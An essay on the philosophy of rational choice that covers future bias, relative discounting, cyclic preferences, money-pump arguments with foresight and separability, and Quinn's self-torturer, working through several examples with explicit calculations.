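Defenders of future bias would have a stronger case if they could explain why past pains matter less. Some appeal to the nature of time. If the past, present and future are all equally real, and "past" means only "earlier than now", then caring less about past pain looks as arbitrary as caring less about what happens to one's left. Podgorski goes through the theories on which time really passes, and they don't obviously do better. If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. If the past exists and the future doesn't yet, past pains should if anything matter more. Future bias would fit a theory on which the future exists and the past no longer does, but hardly anybody believes that.

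He also describes a patient who can either have an hour of painful surgery tomorrow or travel back to the Middle Ages and have two hours of it there. The medieval operation would be centuries in the past, but she would still have to go through it, so she has no reason to prefer it. People seem to care about whether a pain is still to come in their own lives. This may be because a person's present thoughts and feelings affect those of her later self but not those of her earlier self. Podgorski doubts this explanation too, because a teacher influences her students' beliefs, just as her own teachers influenced hers, and that gives her no reason to care more about her students than about her teachers.

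There may be no deeper explanation. That needn't defeat the view, since it is also hard to explain why pain matters without mentioning how it feels. But a defender who says there is no deeper explanation is relying on the intuition about the hospital, and can't also offer an independent argument for it.

### Two standards for discounting

Callender compares how philosophers and economists treat these preferences. Philosophers usually think it irrational to care less about a reward merely because it is further in the future, but many of them accept caring less about the past. Economists allow people to discount the future by a constant factor and mostly ignore the past. He asks what would happen if economists applied time consistency, their standard for preferences about the future, to preferences about the past as well.

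If we extend a constant discount factor into the past, past pains count more than present ones. If each day of delay multiplies a pain's weight by 0.95, each day into the past divides it by 0.95. An hour of pain yesterday then counts as 1.05 hours today, and an hour a year ago counts as more than a hundred million. Nobody feels like this. We could instead let the weights fall in both directions from the present, but then they would be inconsistent, because the peak moves as time passes. Even if Maria doesn't discount the future, on Monday she gives an hour of pain on Tuesday the same weight as an hour on Wednesday, and by Wednesday morning she gives the Tuesday hour less than a tenth of the weight of the Wednesday hour. Callender concludes that nobody can discount the past and be time-consistent. Economists who condemn hyperbolic discounting for its inconsistency should therefore condemn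 future bias as well.

They could reply that consistency matters because an inconsistent person abandons her plans, and plans concern only the future. Lattimore and Hutter's condition for a consistent agent, for example, compares the agent's weights only for the present and later dates. Maria satisfies that condition, since every day she gives equal weight to every hour ahead of her.

Callender thinks that leaving out the past is not as harmless as economists suppose. Besides Dougherty's pills, he mentions bargaining, in which a person may accept a lower price for work he has already done than for the same work in advance. Suppose a house painter would want $300 in advance for two unpleasant days on a ladder, but settles for $200 once they are over. Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues that this kind of shift is irrational, because a person should trade an experience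 against other goods at the same rate whether it is past or future. By that standard, the painter should still think the two days were worth $300. But he may also settle for $200 because he can no longer threaten to leave the house unpainted.

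## A round trip through three cities

Maria's ranking of the two operations reversed once and then stayed that way. A commenter under *a confusion about preference orderings* imagines a traveller whose wishes keep changing. She wants to go from Chicago to New York, then to San Francisco, then back to Chicago, and so on without end. The commenter thinks this may be silly and wasteful but isn't illogical.

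The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a similar trip as a warning. He said that someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will "waste a lot of time on taxi rides" (quoted in Yudkowsky 2017, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*). But as *consistencies as meta preferences* points out, a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose has good reason to take the same rides, even though they take time and money.

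These are different people. Suppose that the traveller, Nina, spends a month in each city. At every time of evaluation $t$ she has these preferences:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(\text{Chicago},\ \text{January})&\succ_t(\text{New York},\ \text{January})\\
(\text{New York},\ \text{February})&\succ_t(\text{San Francisco},\ \text{February})\\
(\text{San Francisco},\ \text{March})&\succ_t(\text{Chicago},\ \text{March})
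\end{aligned}
$$

Nina's preferences, like Theo's about his shirts, concern different dates, and they form a cycle only if we leave out the months. She can say where she wants to be in March, but someone who had all three preferences about the same month couldn't say where they wanted to be that month.

So Nina visits states in a circle without ranking them in a circle. A person can also rank states in a circle and never leave home, perhaps because there are no flights. To see whether Nina benefits from travelling, we have to add up what she gets over many months.

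### A worse state on the way to a better one

nostalgebraist's post has a simpler journey, with no circle in it. An agent likes state C best, A next and B least. She starts in A, and the only way to C is through B. nostalgebraist thinks she should obviously go to B, and assumes in a footnote that she doesn't discount later steps so heavily that this stops being true.

We can work out how heavily that would be. Let each step in A be worth 1, each step in B worth 0 and each step in C worth 2, and let her discount by a constant factor $\delta$. If she stays in A for ever, she gets

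$$1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

If she spends the first step in B and every later step in C, she gets

$$0+2\delta+2\delta^2+\dots=\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

The detour is better exactly when $\delta>½$. When $\delta$ is 0.9, staying is worth 10 and the detour 18. When $\delta$ is 0.4, staying is worth 1.67 and the detour 1.33.

Two agents with these factors rank the three states the same way and know the same routes, but one leaves A and the other doesn't. An observer who sees the first go to B and the second stay in A would be wrong to infer that the first likes B better than A, or that the second likes A better than C.

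More generally, if the states are worth $a$, $b$ and $c$ per step, the detour is better when

$$\delta>\frac{a-b}{c-b}.$$

If B were worth −3, for example, $\delta$ would have to be more than 0.8. A longer detour also requires more patience. If she had to spend ten steps in B, each worth 0, like someone training for a profession, $\delta^{10}$ would have to be more than ½, which means $\delta$ would have to be more than about 0.933.

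With a constant discount factor, she either leaves at once or never wants to leave, but with quasi-hyperbolic weights she may always intend to leave at the next step. If $\beta=0.5$ and $\delta=0.9$, staying forever is worth 5.5, leaving now is worth 9, and leaving after one more step in A is worth 9.1. So she stays one more step, and then faces the same values again. If she is naive and doesn't foresee this, she never gets to C, even though at every step she would rather leave immediately than never.

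### Reward, value and policy

People can easily get confused about whether this agent "prefers" A to B. nostalgebraist recommends the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of how programs can learn to act from numerical rewards. This vocabulary has separate terms for things that an arrow between two states does not distinguish.

The reward $r(s)$ is what a step in state $s$ is worth, however she got there. The transitions are the moves open to her from each state. The value $V(s)$ is the reward in $s$ plus the discounted rewards that follow if she acts as well as she can from then on:

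$$V(s)=r(s)+\delta\max_{s'}V(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states she can be in at the next step, including $s$ if she can stay. Her policy is what she does in each state. The best policy is always to go to the available state with the highest value, which may not be the one with the highest reward.

| State | Reward | Value if $\delta=0.4$ | Value if $\delta=0.9$ | Value if $\delta=0.9$ and she can go straight from A to C |
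|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.67 | 17.2 | 19 |
| B | 0 | 1.33 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 2 | 3.33 | 20 | 20 |

When $\delta$ is 0.9, a step in A has a higher reward than a step in B, but B has the higher value because it is one step nearer to C. (The 17.2 is what she gets if she spends one more step in A before setting out.) If somebody builds a road from A to C, her rewards stay the same, but the value of A rises above that of B, and she no longer has any reason to go to B.

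nostalgebraist would keep the word "preference" for rewards. If we used it for values, an agent who thought of a clever plan with five stages would suddenly prefer each stage to the one before, and would lose these preferences if she found a short cut. That would make it hard to distinguish what she wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means, so nostalgebraist's usage seems better.

Another commenter objects that the agent in the diagram cares only about the moves between states. If the move from A to B is bad enough to outweigh the good of the move from B to C, she may never reach C. This is an odd reading of the detour but a natural way to think about Nina, who may care more about arriving in a city than about being there.

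### Why she should stop at the best city

Suppose first that Nina doesn't care about arriving. A month in San Francisco is worth 3 to her, a month in New York 2 and a month in Chicago 1, whatever she did before. She can stay in any city as long as she likes. Then no endless trip is better for her than staying in the best city on the route.

To prove this, let $M$ be the worth of a month in that city, and start counting when she is there. Let $r_k$ be what she gets $k$ months later if she keeps travelling. Since no city on the trip is worth more than $M$,

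$$\sum_{k\ge0}\delta^k r_k\ \le\ \sum_{k\ge0}\delta^k M=\frac{M}{1-\delta},$$

and the right-hand side is what she gets by staying. The two sides are equal only if every city on the trip is worth $M$. With a factor of 0.9, going round for ever from San Francisco is worth about 20.4 to her and staying there is worth 30. Fares would make travelling even worse. The proof doesn't need a constant discount factor, since the same comparison works for any positive weights with a finite total.

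If the three cities were worth the same, Nina would lose nothing by going round for free, which is what nostalgebraist claims about cycles in general. But she would be worse off if she paid any fare.

The proof also assumes that she can stay in a city. If the law made her leave each city after a month, she still wouldn't go round all three, because she could alternate between San Francisco and New York, which is worth about 25.3. She would include Chicago only if something else kept her from returning so soon.

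### When it is worth paying for every lap

Now suppose that Nina gets bored. A month in a city where she spent the previous month is worth 1, a month in a city she has just reached is worth 2, and each journey costs 0.5. If she moves every month, she gets 1.5 a month after paying the fare, so the comparison is

$$\frac{1.5}{1-\delta}>\frac{1}{1-\delta},$$

which holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1. On each lap she pays 1.5 in fares and is back where she started, but she has had 6 units of enjoyment. That leaves her with 4.5, compared with 3 if she had stayed at home. She would do well to keep travelling at any fare below 1.

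Two cities would be enough for this, since New York and Chicago are each a change from the other. If a city felt fresh only after two months away, she would need all three.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because Nina's cities no longer have a fixed worth. We can restore the fixed worths by following nostalgebraist's rule that everything the agent cares about belongs in the description of the states. "In Chicago, just arrived" is then a different state from "in Chicago since last month". The first is always worth 1.5 after the fare, and the second is always worth 1. But Nina can't stay in the first state, because by next month she will no longer have just arrived.

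So when somebody pays for lap after lap, we can't tell from the payments whether she is irrational. She may like arriving, as Nina does. She may value the cities at fixed amounts and fail to notice that she should stop at the best one, which is a mistake in planning. Or she may have cyclic preferences about where to be.

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* makes a similar point about a customer who keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another. He may not care which pizza he ends up with and simply enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, as Theo might enjoy haggling.

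AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* cautions that an observer may be able to describe someone's behaviour as coherent even when it isn't. We can sometimes test such a description by removing the enjoyment it assumes. If the customer can change his order by pressing a button, without the waiter moving, there is no joke left to enjoy. Similarly, a dealer could offer Nina tickets like Theo's, which determine the city where she will spend next March. Exchanging them gives her no arrivals, so she won't pay to end up with her original ticket, whereas someone with cyclic preferences about next March might.

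*consistencies as meta preferences* argues that even this isn't enough, because we must also know which of her preferences a person wants to have. Someone whose favourite film depends on his mood may want more control over his moods without wanting to lose them. By this standard, Nina's laps make sense if she likes being restless, and are more doubtful if she wishes she could settle down. That is worth knowing, but wishing to be rid of a desire doesn't make it cyclic. If she can't help being restless, travelling may still be the best she can do.

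### Discounting that depends on the gap

Nina's travels took her through a cycle of states, but her preferences were not cyclic. Discounting can give a person cyclic preferences about when to be paid, even if that person stays in one place.

An ordinary discount function gives each reward a weight that depends on its own delay or date. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003), in *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, allow the weight to depend on both of the dates that a person is comparing. In the version that Ok and Masatlioglu published in 2007 as *A Theory of (Relative) Discounting*, they call this relative discounting. In the simplest case, only the gap matters. A person prefers $x$ on date $t$ to $y$ on a later date $s$ when

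$$u(x)>w(s-t)\,u(y),$$

where $u$ is the utility of a reward when she gets it and $w$ is the weight for the gap.

Suppose that Maria discounts in this way, that dollars measure her utility, and that $w$ is 0.8 for a gap of one step and 0.7 for a gap of two. She can have $100 now, $120 after one step or $144 after two. Her comparisons are:

$$
\begin{aligned}
100&>0.8\times120=96\\
120&>0.8\times144=115.2\\
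0.7\times144=100.8&>100
\end{aligned}
$$

She prefers the $100 to the $120, the $120 to the $144, and the $144 to the $100. She has all three preferences at the same time, so this isn't a change of mind like her earlier reversal over $100 and $110.

No discounted sum can represent these preferences. It would have to give the $120 some weight $d_1$ and the $144 some weight $d_2$, such that

$$100>120\,d_1>144\,d_2>100,$$

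and then 100 would be greater than itself. Hyperbolic weights don't help, and neither does measuring the rewards in something other than dollars. Any method that gives each dated reward a score of its own will put the three scores in order, and Maria's preferences have no order. For the same reason, as nostalgebraist notes, a reward function can't express preferences that go round like rock, paper and scissors.

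With an ordinary discount function $D$, the weight for the gap between two dates is a ratio, and the ratios multiply:

$$\frac{D(1)}{D(0)}\times\frac{D(2)}{D(1)}=\frac{D(2)}{D(0)}.$$

Ok and Masatlioglu show that preferences of the kind they study are transitive if and only if the weights combine like this. Maria's weight for one step is 0.8, so her weight for two would have to be 0.64. The $144 would then count as $92.16 against the $100, and the cycle would disappear. Her actual weight of 0.7 makes her more patient about two steps together than about the same two steps taken separately. She has a cycle whenever the reward grows at each step by a constant factor between about 1.195 and 1.25, and here the factor is 1.2.

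If her weight for two steps were below 0.64, she could have a cycle in the other direction. Ok and Masatlioglu describe a person who would wait a week to get $200 instead of $100, and another week to get $250 instead of $200, but would rather have $100 today than $250 in two weeks. They don't find this very odd. These preferences could result from a procedure that Ariel Rubinstein suggested, in which people ignore dates that seem similar and prizes that seem similar. A week may seem like no delay to such a person, while two weeks seem like a real one. Jay got into his cycle over the three jobs in much the same way, by disregarding small differences in pay.

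Maria's cycle needs a different explanation. Perhaps she mainly dislikes having to wait at all and doesn't much mind whether the wait is one step or two. If so, she should weigh every reward from today, giving the $120 a weight of 0.8 and the $144 a weight of 0.7. The $100, $120 and $144 would then be worth 100, 96 and 100.8 to her, so she would rank the $144 first, the $100 second and the $120 last, with no cycle. She gets a cycle because she compares the $120 with the $144 as if the date of the $120 were the present. Her dislike of waiting at all gives her no reason to do that, since she would have to wait for either.

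One of Ok and Masatlioglu's axioms rules out cycles that involve only two dates, such as preferring $x$ now to $z$ tomorrow, $z$ tomorrow to $y$ tomorrow, and $y$ tomorrow to $x$ now. They attribute this kind of cycle to irrationality in how a person combines times and prizes, whereas a cycle over three dates can come from the passage of time. The distinction is useful for describing people, since we can see how someone would fall into a cycle over three dates, but it is less convincing as a standard of rationality. If Maria has to sign today for one of the three payments, she is as stuck as Jay was with his jobs, even though the payments fall on three dates instead of two.

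She can reach a decision if the choices come one at a time. Suppose she can take the $100 now or wait, and if she waits, she can take the $120 at the next step or wait again for the $144. Assume her weights still depend only on the gap at the next step. By backward induction, she predicts that she will then take the $120, because the $144 will count as only $115.20. So her choice now is between $100 and a payment that counts as $96, and she takes the $100. Ok and Masatlioglu prove that a person with the kind of preferences they study always has at least one choice that this sort of reasoning does not rule out, even over an endless series of dates, as long as the rewards stay within suitable bounds.

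In a footnote, nostalgebraist suggests that the real objection to cyclic preferences may be that nobody can define what it would mean to plan with them. Maria's case supports this only in part. She can plan when the order of her decisions is fixed, but the order then partly determines choices that her preferences should determine. She ends up with $100 now, though she would rather have had the $144.

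## Paying to return to the first contract

Maria's cycle over $100, $120 and $144 made it hard for her to plan, but nobody profited from it. In 1955, Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes described a man, Mr. S., whose cycle costs him money. Contract A would make him a full professor at $5,000 a year, contract B an associate professor at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers A to B, B to C and C to A because he would give up $500 a year for a higher rank, but not $1,000. Jay had much the same reasons with his three jobs.

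Gustafsson retells the story with a corrupt dean. Mr. S arrives with contract A. The dean hints that contract C, an assistant professorship, might be available, and Mr. S bribes him with $20 to get it. Mr. S then pays another $20 to exchange C for B, which carries more prestige for slightly less money, and a third $20 to exchange B for A. He now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean is hinting at contract C again.

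Mr. S might try to save his money by never paying for an exchange. Gustafsson replies that if Mr. S prefers C to A, he must prefer it by some margin, so he must be willing to pay some amount, however small. The argument also works if he has to attend an extra committee meeting instead of paying, provided that he minds committee meetings. Giving away money wouldn't be irrational either if he didn't mind losing it.

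It isn't clear that the 1955 paper was meant as an argument about losing money. Gustafsson notes that Davidson and his coauthors credited the example to Norman Dalkey, and suggests that they may only have wanted to show that Mr. S would regret whichever contract he chose. Most later writers took the lost money to be the point.

### Whether separate choices can reveal a cycle

The economist Ludwig von Mises had already rejected the reasoning behind such stories in *Human Action* (1949). He argued that a person never performs two actions at the same instant. If a man chooses A over B and then B over C, we therefore may not combine the two choices into a single ranking, however short the interval between them. If he then chooses C over A, we learn only that his valuations are not fixed.

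Mises thought that economists construct a person's scale of values from his actions, and that it doesn't exist before them, so nobody can use it to judge them. He also distinguished rationality from constancy. Logical consistency belongs to thinking, where all the parts of a system hold at once, whereas actions come one after another and have to suit changing conditions. A speculator who makes a plan in the morning and abandons it by noon may be pursuing profit the whole time. Mises called it "simply stubborn" to keep to old principles merely for the sake of constancy after one's valuations have changed.

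Block and Barnett (2012), in *Transitivity and the Money Pump*, apply this to the money pump. Jones prefers an apple to a banana at one time, a banana to a carrot later, and a carrot to an apple later still. Block and Barnett see no reason why these three separate events should be related. Jones may lose $3 by trading until he gets back the carrot he started with, but a man who loses $3 in a casino isn't irrational if he enjoyed the gambling. An American may pay $5 to change his money for a trip to Canada and another $5 to change it back after calling off the trip, and most people have done something similar.

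These examples are convincing, but neither involves a cycle. The gambler bought an evening's entertainment, and the traveller changed his mind. Mr. S, by contrast, is supposed to have all three preferences the whole time he is in the dean's office. Block and Barnett concede that the money pump would be a serious and perhaps fatal problem for their position if people could make truly simultaneous choices. They think real people are safe from it because people have to act in sequence.

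The concession seems to give away more than intended, because people can have several preferences at once even though they act on them one at a time. At seven in the morning, Maria had one preference about her breakfast cup and another about her evening cup. Suppose the dean gives Mr. S a form asking which contract he would take if the only options were A and B, if they were B and C, and if they were C and A. A die will decide which answer counts. Mr. S writes A, B and C, reads the form through and signs it. He writes the answers one at a time, but when he signs the form, he stands by all three.

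Mises could still doubt that the form proves anything, since Mr. S might have wavered while filling it in. Mises is right that a series of choices never strictly proves a cycle. Halevy's students showed how readily people's rankings drift, so an observer who saw only three exchanges and three payments should take that possibility seriously. But this is an objection to inferring a cycle from what somebody does. The money-pump argument is about what follows if a person has a cycle at every moment, and Gustafsson stipulates in his examples that the preferences stay the same throughout. The argument therefore doesn't apply to Mr. S if he changed his mind between exchanges.

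Mises would probably say that no such person exists, because a preference exists only in an action. That would make the money pump harmless, but it wouldn't defend cyclic preferences, because three preferences could never exist together and so nobody could have transitive preferences either. Mises accepted something close to this. He held that a man who acted inconstantly just to prove that irrational action was possible would be choosing an unsuitable means to an unusual goal.

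In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper (2014) argues that a preference cycle requires several choices, spread over time. Gustafsson had argued in 2013 that the sequence of trades was unnecessary, because the department head could offer Mr. S all three contracts at once, and whichever he took, he would prefer another. Piper replies that if Mr. S chooses only once and takes B, then B is what he most prefers. She relies here on the theory of revealed preference, which she thinks Davidson and his coauthors accepted and on which a person's preferences are what his choices reveal. Mr. S could have a cycle only if he had also made other choices at other times.

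She adds that anyone who rejects revealed preference must give another account of what a preference is. Gustafsson later gave one, on which a preference is a disposition to rank one thing above another if one were to compare them. On this account, Mr. S can prefer A to B even while he is taking B. Piper doesn't defend revealed preference herself. She finds it hard to imagine a single event that reveals two inconsistent preferences, and has suggested that this is enough reason to reject the theory. Her argument therefore seems to establish, correctly, that a single choice can't reveal a cycle, but not that a person can't have cyclic preferences at a single moment.

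### Three offers and a refusal

Even if Mr. S does have cyclic preferences throughout the meeting, he might protect his money by thinking ahead. Frederic Schick wrote in 1986 that once such a person sees "which way the wind is blowing" he may well refuse to trade (quoted in Rabinowicz, *Money Pump with Foresight*). The LessWrong post that drew preferences as arrows between states makes a similar objection. Someone who starts with $10 and follows the arrows all the way round will return to her original state with $7. If she can plan, the post says, she will see this and do something else, though it doesn't say what.

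Backward induction gives an answer. Suppose Mr. S knows that the dean will offer him C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging $20 for each trade, and will stop as soon as Mr. S refuses one.

If he reached the third offer, he would have B and be $40 poorer. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he would accept and finish with A, $60 poorer. At the second offer he would have C and be $20 poorer. He would rather stay there than finish with A and be $60 poorer, so he would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore means getting C for $20, which he prefers to keeping A. He pays $20 for the assistant professorship and makes no further trades.

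So planning prevents the loss here, because Mr. S has paid for something he prefers to what he had. Rabinowicz points out that whenever the offers stop at the first refusal, a person who correctly predicts her own choices will accept the first trade only if she prefers the eventual outcome to what she already has. He and Edward McClennen had both concluded that foresight protects against the money pump, but in the autumn of 1997 Rabinowicz found a version in which it doesn't.

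### A waiter who offers to change the pizza

A LessWrong commenter gives a similar example. A diner cares only about which pizza she eats and how much money she has. She prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, each by more than $1. She has ordered A. Before the kitchen makes her pizza, the waiter will offer $N$ times to change her order for $1, and she knows what $N$ is. Each offer is to switch to the pizza she prefers to the one she has on order. If she refuses, she keeps her order, and the waiter still makes any remaining offers.

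The commenter thinks that a diner with foresight will refuse every offer but the last. With two offers, the reasoning goes, she knows that if she changes to B she will then change to C. She likes C less than A, so she refuses the first offer and changes to B at the second.

To test this, start with one offer. The diner can keep A for nothing or have B for $1, so she changes to B.

With two offers, the diner knows that she will accept the second whatever she has on order by then. If she refuses the first, she will change A to B at the second and pay $1. If she accepts the first, she will have B on order, change it to C at the second, and pay $2 in all. She prefers C to B by more than the extra dollar, so she accepts the first offer. The commenter compared C with A, but the diner can't count on getting A by refusing the first offer, because she would give it up at the second.

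Suppose there are three offers. If she refuses the first, she has A on order with two offers to come, and we have just seen that she will finish with C for $2. If she accepts the first, she has B on order with two offers to come, and by the same reasoning she will accept both and finish with A for $3. She prefers A to C by more than a dollar, so she accepts again.

| Number of offers | Result if she refuses the first | Result if she accepts the first | What she does |
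|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A for nothing | B for $1 | accepts |
| 2 | B for $1 | C for $2 | accepts |
| 3 | C for $2 | A for $3 | accepts |

So the diner accepts all three offers and ends up with the pizza she first ordered and $3 less. She could have had the same pizza and kept the $3 by refusing every offer. She knew all this in advance and predicted each of her choices correctly. With six offers, she would complete the cycle twice and lose $6.

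Rabinowicz's pump has the same structure. He imagines a persistent exploiter who repeats any refused offer at the next stage, and he proves that a person who reasons backwards will then trade at every stage, for a cycle of any length and any number of rounds. The proof generalizes the reasoning in the table. If she will accept every later offer, accepting this one moves her final result one step further round the cycle, and she prefers each step to the one before it, even after paying for it. The proof requires only that the payments never add up to enough to change her preferences.

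The diner may not trust these predictions. If she refuses the first offer although her own reasoning told her to accept it, she has acted irrationally, and she may have no reason to be confident that she will choose rationally at the next offer. Backward induction assumes that she would still be confident of this.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later designed a pump that avoids this problem. The dean begins by asking Mr. S for $20 to let him keep contract A. If Mr. S refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B at no charge. If he refuses that too, the dean will offer to exchange A for C, also at no charge. The meeting ends as soon as Mr. S accepts an offer.

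At the last offer, he would take C, which he prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get him C, so he would take B, which he prefers to C. Refusing the first offer would therefore get him B. He prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so he pays $20 for A, the contract he already holds.

Each acceptance ends the meeting, so Mr. S never has to predict what he would do after choosing irrationally. Suppose he could reach the last offer without choosing irrationally. He would then still trust himself to take C there, which would make his refusal of B irrational. This contradicts the supposition, so he can reach the last offer only by choosing irrationally. The same reasoning one step earlier shows that refusing the first offer is also irrational. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which someone pays over a million dollars to keep what he could have had for free.

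### Whether past choices may count

The diner can still object that she would refuse all three offers. According to the argument, she would accept the last one, because after refusing twice she would have A on order and could have B for $1, and she prefers B. This prediction rests on an assumption that Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. If we draw all the choices a person might face as a branching tree, separability is the claim that whether an option is rational at one point in the tree depends only on the parts that can still be reached from there.

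Without this assumption, the argument fails. Suppose the diner has accepted two offers, so that she has C on order and has paid $2. The waiter offers A for a third dollar. If she may take into account that she could have had A for nothing, she may refuse on those grounds, and the pump stops. (She would still have C when she would rather have kept A. To keep A, she has to refuse every offer, including the ones she would like to accept.)

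Many people find this response obvious. A person who sees that acting on each preference in turn will cost her $3 for nothing has learned something about how to act on her preferences, and it would be strange if rationality required her to ignore it. Piper thinks remembering the past and planning accordingly are essential to rational choice. In her account, Schick answers the pump by saying that Mr. S should review his past choices, notice the pattern and stop, while McClennen says he should resolve in advance to keep to his choice. Both answers require past choices to matter to present ones.

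Separability allows the diner to remember everything that has happened and to learn from it about the waiter or herself, although critics sometimes say that it gives people no memory. If refusing now will discourage waiters from trying the same trick next week, she can count that as a reason too, because the effect is still in the future. Separability only prevents her from treating a lost opportunity as a reason in its own right.

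Gustafsson defends the assumption by considering three ways a resolute person might keep to a plan of refusing. If she refuses B while preferring it, all things considered, she chooses against everything she cares about at that moment. If adopting the plan changes her preferences so that she now wants A most, she avoids the loss only by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests something was wrong with them. She might also dislike being exploited for its own sake, so that A after three payments is a worse outcome than A alone. But then she is giving weight to a sunk cost, since by the third offer she can no longer have A for free, whatever she does.

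The point about sunk costs is persuasive in ordinary cases. Somebody who has paid for a bad meal has no reason to finish it just because she paid. But the diner choosing between two pizzas wants to avoid another payment in a series she can see is pointless, not to justify a past expense, and a follower of McClennen will deny that her preference between the pizzas settles whether she should pay. Gustafsson's argument is therefore likely to convince people who already think that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. Others can accept every step of the backward induction and blame separability rather than the cycle.

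Rabinowicz takes a position between the two. He suggests that a person should consider only the plans she expects to carry out if she adopts them, and choose the best of these. If the diner knows that she sticks to her plans, she may plan to refuse every offer. If she knows that she will give in at the last offer, that plan is not available to her, and she does best to reason backwards. Her loss therefore depends partly on her self-control. On this view, resoluteness is a useful ability that people have to different degrees, like a good memory, and lacking it is not irrational.

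### What a loss proves

Although Rabinowicz showed that foresight doesn't protect people from money pumps, he doubts that this makes cyclic preferences irrational. He thinks we have to judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its results, and that an attitude with good grounds can have bad results.

His example concerns beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-five chance that somebody will brainwash her by Friday. After that, she would consider a certain claim only 50 per cent likely. She now thinks the claim is 75 per cent likely to be true even if she is brainwashed. A bookmaker sells her two bets. The first costs $1 and pays $5 if she is brainwashed. The second costs $15 and pays $20 if the claim is true, but he will refund the $15 if she is not brainwashed. Both are fair by her present beliefs. If she is brainwashed, he will offer to buy back the second bet for $10, which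 will then seem fair to her.

She loses $1 whether or not somebody brainwashes her. If nobody does, she loses the $1 she paid for the first bet. If somebody does, she gains $4 on the first bet and loses $5 on the second. She can't avoid the loss by foreseeing it if the bookmaker adds a few cents to each bet and makes his Friday offer regardless of what she does beforehand. But it is sensible for her to distrust what she will believe after being brainwashed, so her sure loss doesn't show that her present beliefs are irrational.

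Cyclic preferences can also seem to have good grounds. In an example by George Schumm that Rabinowicz discusses, someone is choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. She can't distinguish very similar shades. The second box has a visibly nicer blue ball than the first, and the two boxes' red balls look the same to her, as do their green balls, so she prefers the second box. Similarly, she prefers the third box to the second because of its green ball, and the first to the third because of its red one. It is hard to fault any of these preferences on its own.

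Rabinowicz recognises that the comparison with the brainwashed woman is weaker than it looks. She loses money because she expects to get worse at forming beliefs, whereas the diner expects to stay exactly as she is. He responds with the example of a couple who share their savings. The wife prefers a van to a car and a car to a motorbike, while the husband prefers a motorbike to a van. A dealer can sell the wife a van for their car, then the husband a motorbike for the van, then the wife a car for the motorbike, charging a fee each time. The couple lose money even though neither has cyclic preferences and they make only sensible trades. Rabinowicz thinks a person's choices at different times may be no better coordinated than the couple's, and that rationality doesn't require them to be.

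This supports his general claim that a loss over time doesn't prove irrationality, but the support is weaker when the preferences are cyclic. The wife can explain the loss by pointing out that her husband wanted something else, whereas the diner has the same preferences at every offer and can't attribute her loss to anyone else. If she lost money because her choices weren't coordinated, her cyclic preferences made that coordination necessary.

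The argument also needs a careful definition of a loss. Suppose that a benefactor makes Mr. S an endless series of offers within one hour, each adding a little more money. He can stop at any point and keep what he has, but if he accepts every offer, he has to return everything and pay a fee. If preferring more money to less required him to accept every offer, perfectly good preferences would make him pay for nothing. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require this, because Mr. S would foresee the fee and refuse the first offer. Still, wherever he stops, he could have had more by stopping later. Passing up a sure gain therefore doesn't show that someone's preferences are bad, and Gustafsson counts as losses only cases in which somebody pays for what he could have kept.

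### Cycles and indecision

Suppose the dean puts all three contracts on the desk and tells Mr. S to take one. He reaches for A, thinks of the salary and wants C, then thinks of the prestige and wants B, and then wants A again. This looks like indecision, and one might say that he hasn't formed any preferences among the contracts yet. In that case, there would be no preferences to call irrational.

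But indecision and cyclic preferences lead to different behaviour. Someone who can't decide between an apple and an orange usually still can't decide when a penny is added to the orange. Gustafsson uses this to distinguish indecision from indifference, because an indifferent person would take the orange with the penny. An undecided person also has no clear reason to pay for an exchange, whereas Mr. S is ready to pay for each one.

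An undecided person can also lose money, but she doesn't have to. Suppose she has an apple, can trade it for an orange, and can then pay a penny to trade the orange for an apple. She can't decide between the fruits, even when the apple costs a penny, so she might make both trades and end up a penny worse off. But she might just as well keep the orange, so a dealer couldn't rely on her to pay the way the dean can rely on Mr. S.

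A person with cyclic preferences may still be able to choose when she is offered all the options at once. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if some of the options are still worthy of choice from the whole set, and vicious if none are. Mr. S might reason that each contract beats one rival and loses to another, so any of them would do. He would be unable to choose only if his cycle were vicious. But the dean can exploit both kinds of cycle equally, because the dean never has to offer more than two contracts at a time.

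### The self-torturer

Mr. S and the diner both lose money to someone who profits from their preferences, and most people never meet such a person. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a man who does badly because of similar preferences even though he is paid each time he acts on them. Doctors have fitted him with a device that runs an electric current through his body. Its dial goes from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may leave the dial where it is or turn it up by one, and he gets $10,000 each time he turns it up. He can never turn it down.

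The steps are so small that Quinn's "self-torturer" can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each week he would rather turn the dial up and have the money. But the high settings are agonizing, and at 1,000 he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000.

Foresight may not help him. Suppose he will have exactly 1,000 weekly chances to turn the dial. In the last week he will turn it up, whatever its setting. He knows this the week before, so turning it up then means finishing one setting higher with $10,000 more, which he prefers. The same is true in every earlier week, just as it was for the diner at each of the waiter's offers. So he turns the dial all the way to 1,000, even though he foresaw this from the start.

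Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a reasonable setting in advance and stop there, even though he will then prefer to go one further. Tenenbaum and Raffman would not require him to choose the setting in advance, provided that he stops in time. Neither solution fits well with separability. If he planned to stop at 15, the plan is in the past once he gets there, and he can still get another $10,000 for a change he can't feel.

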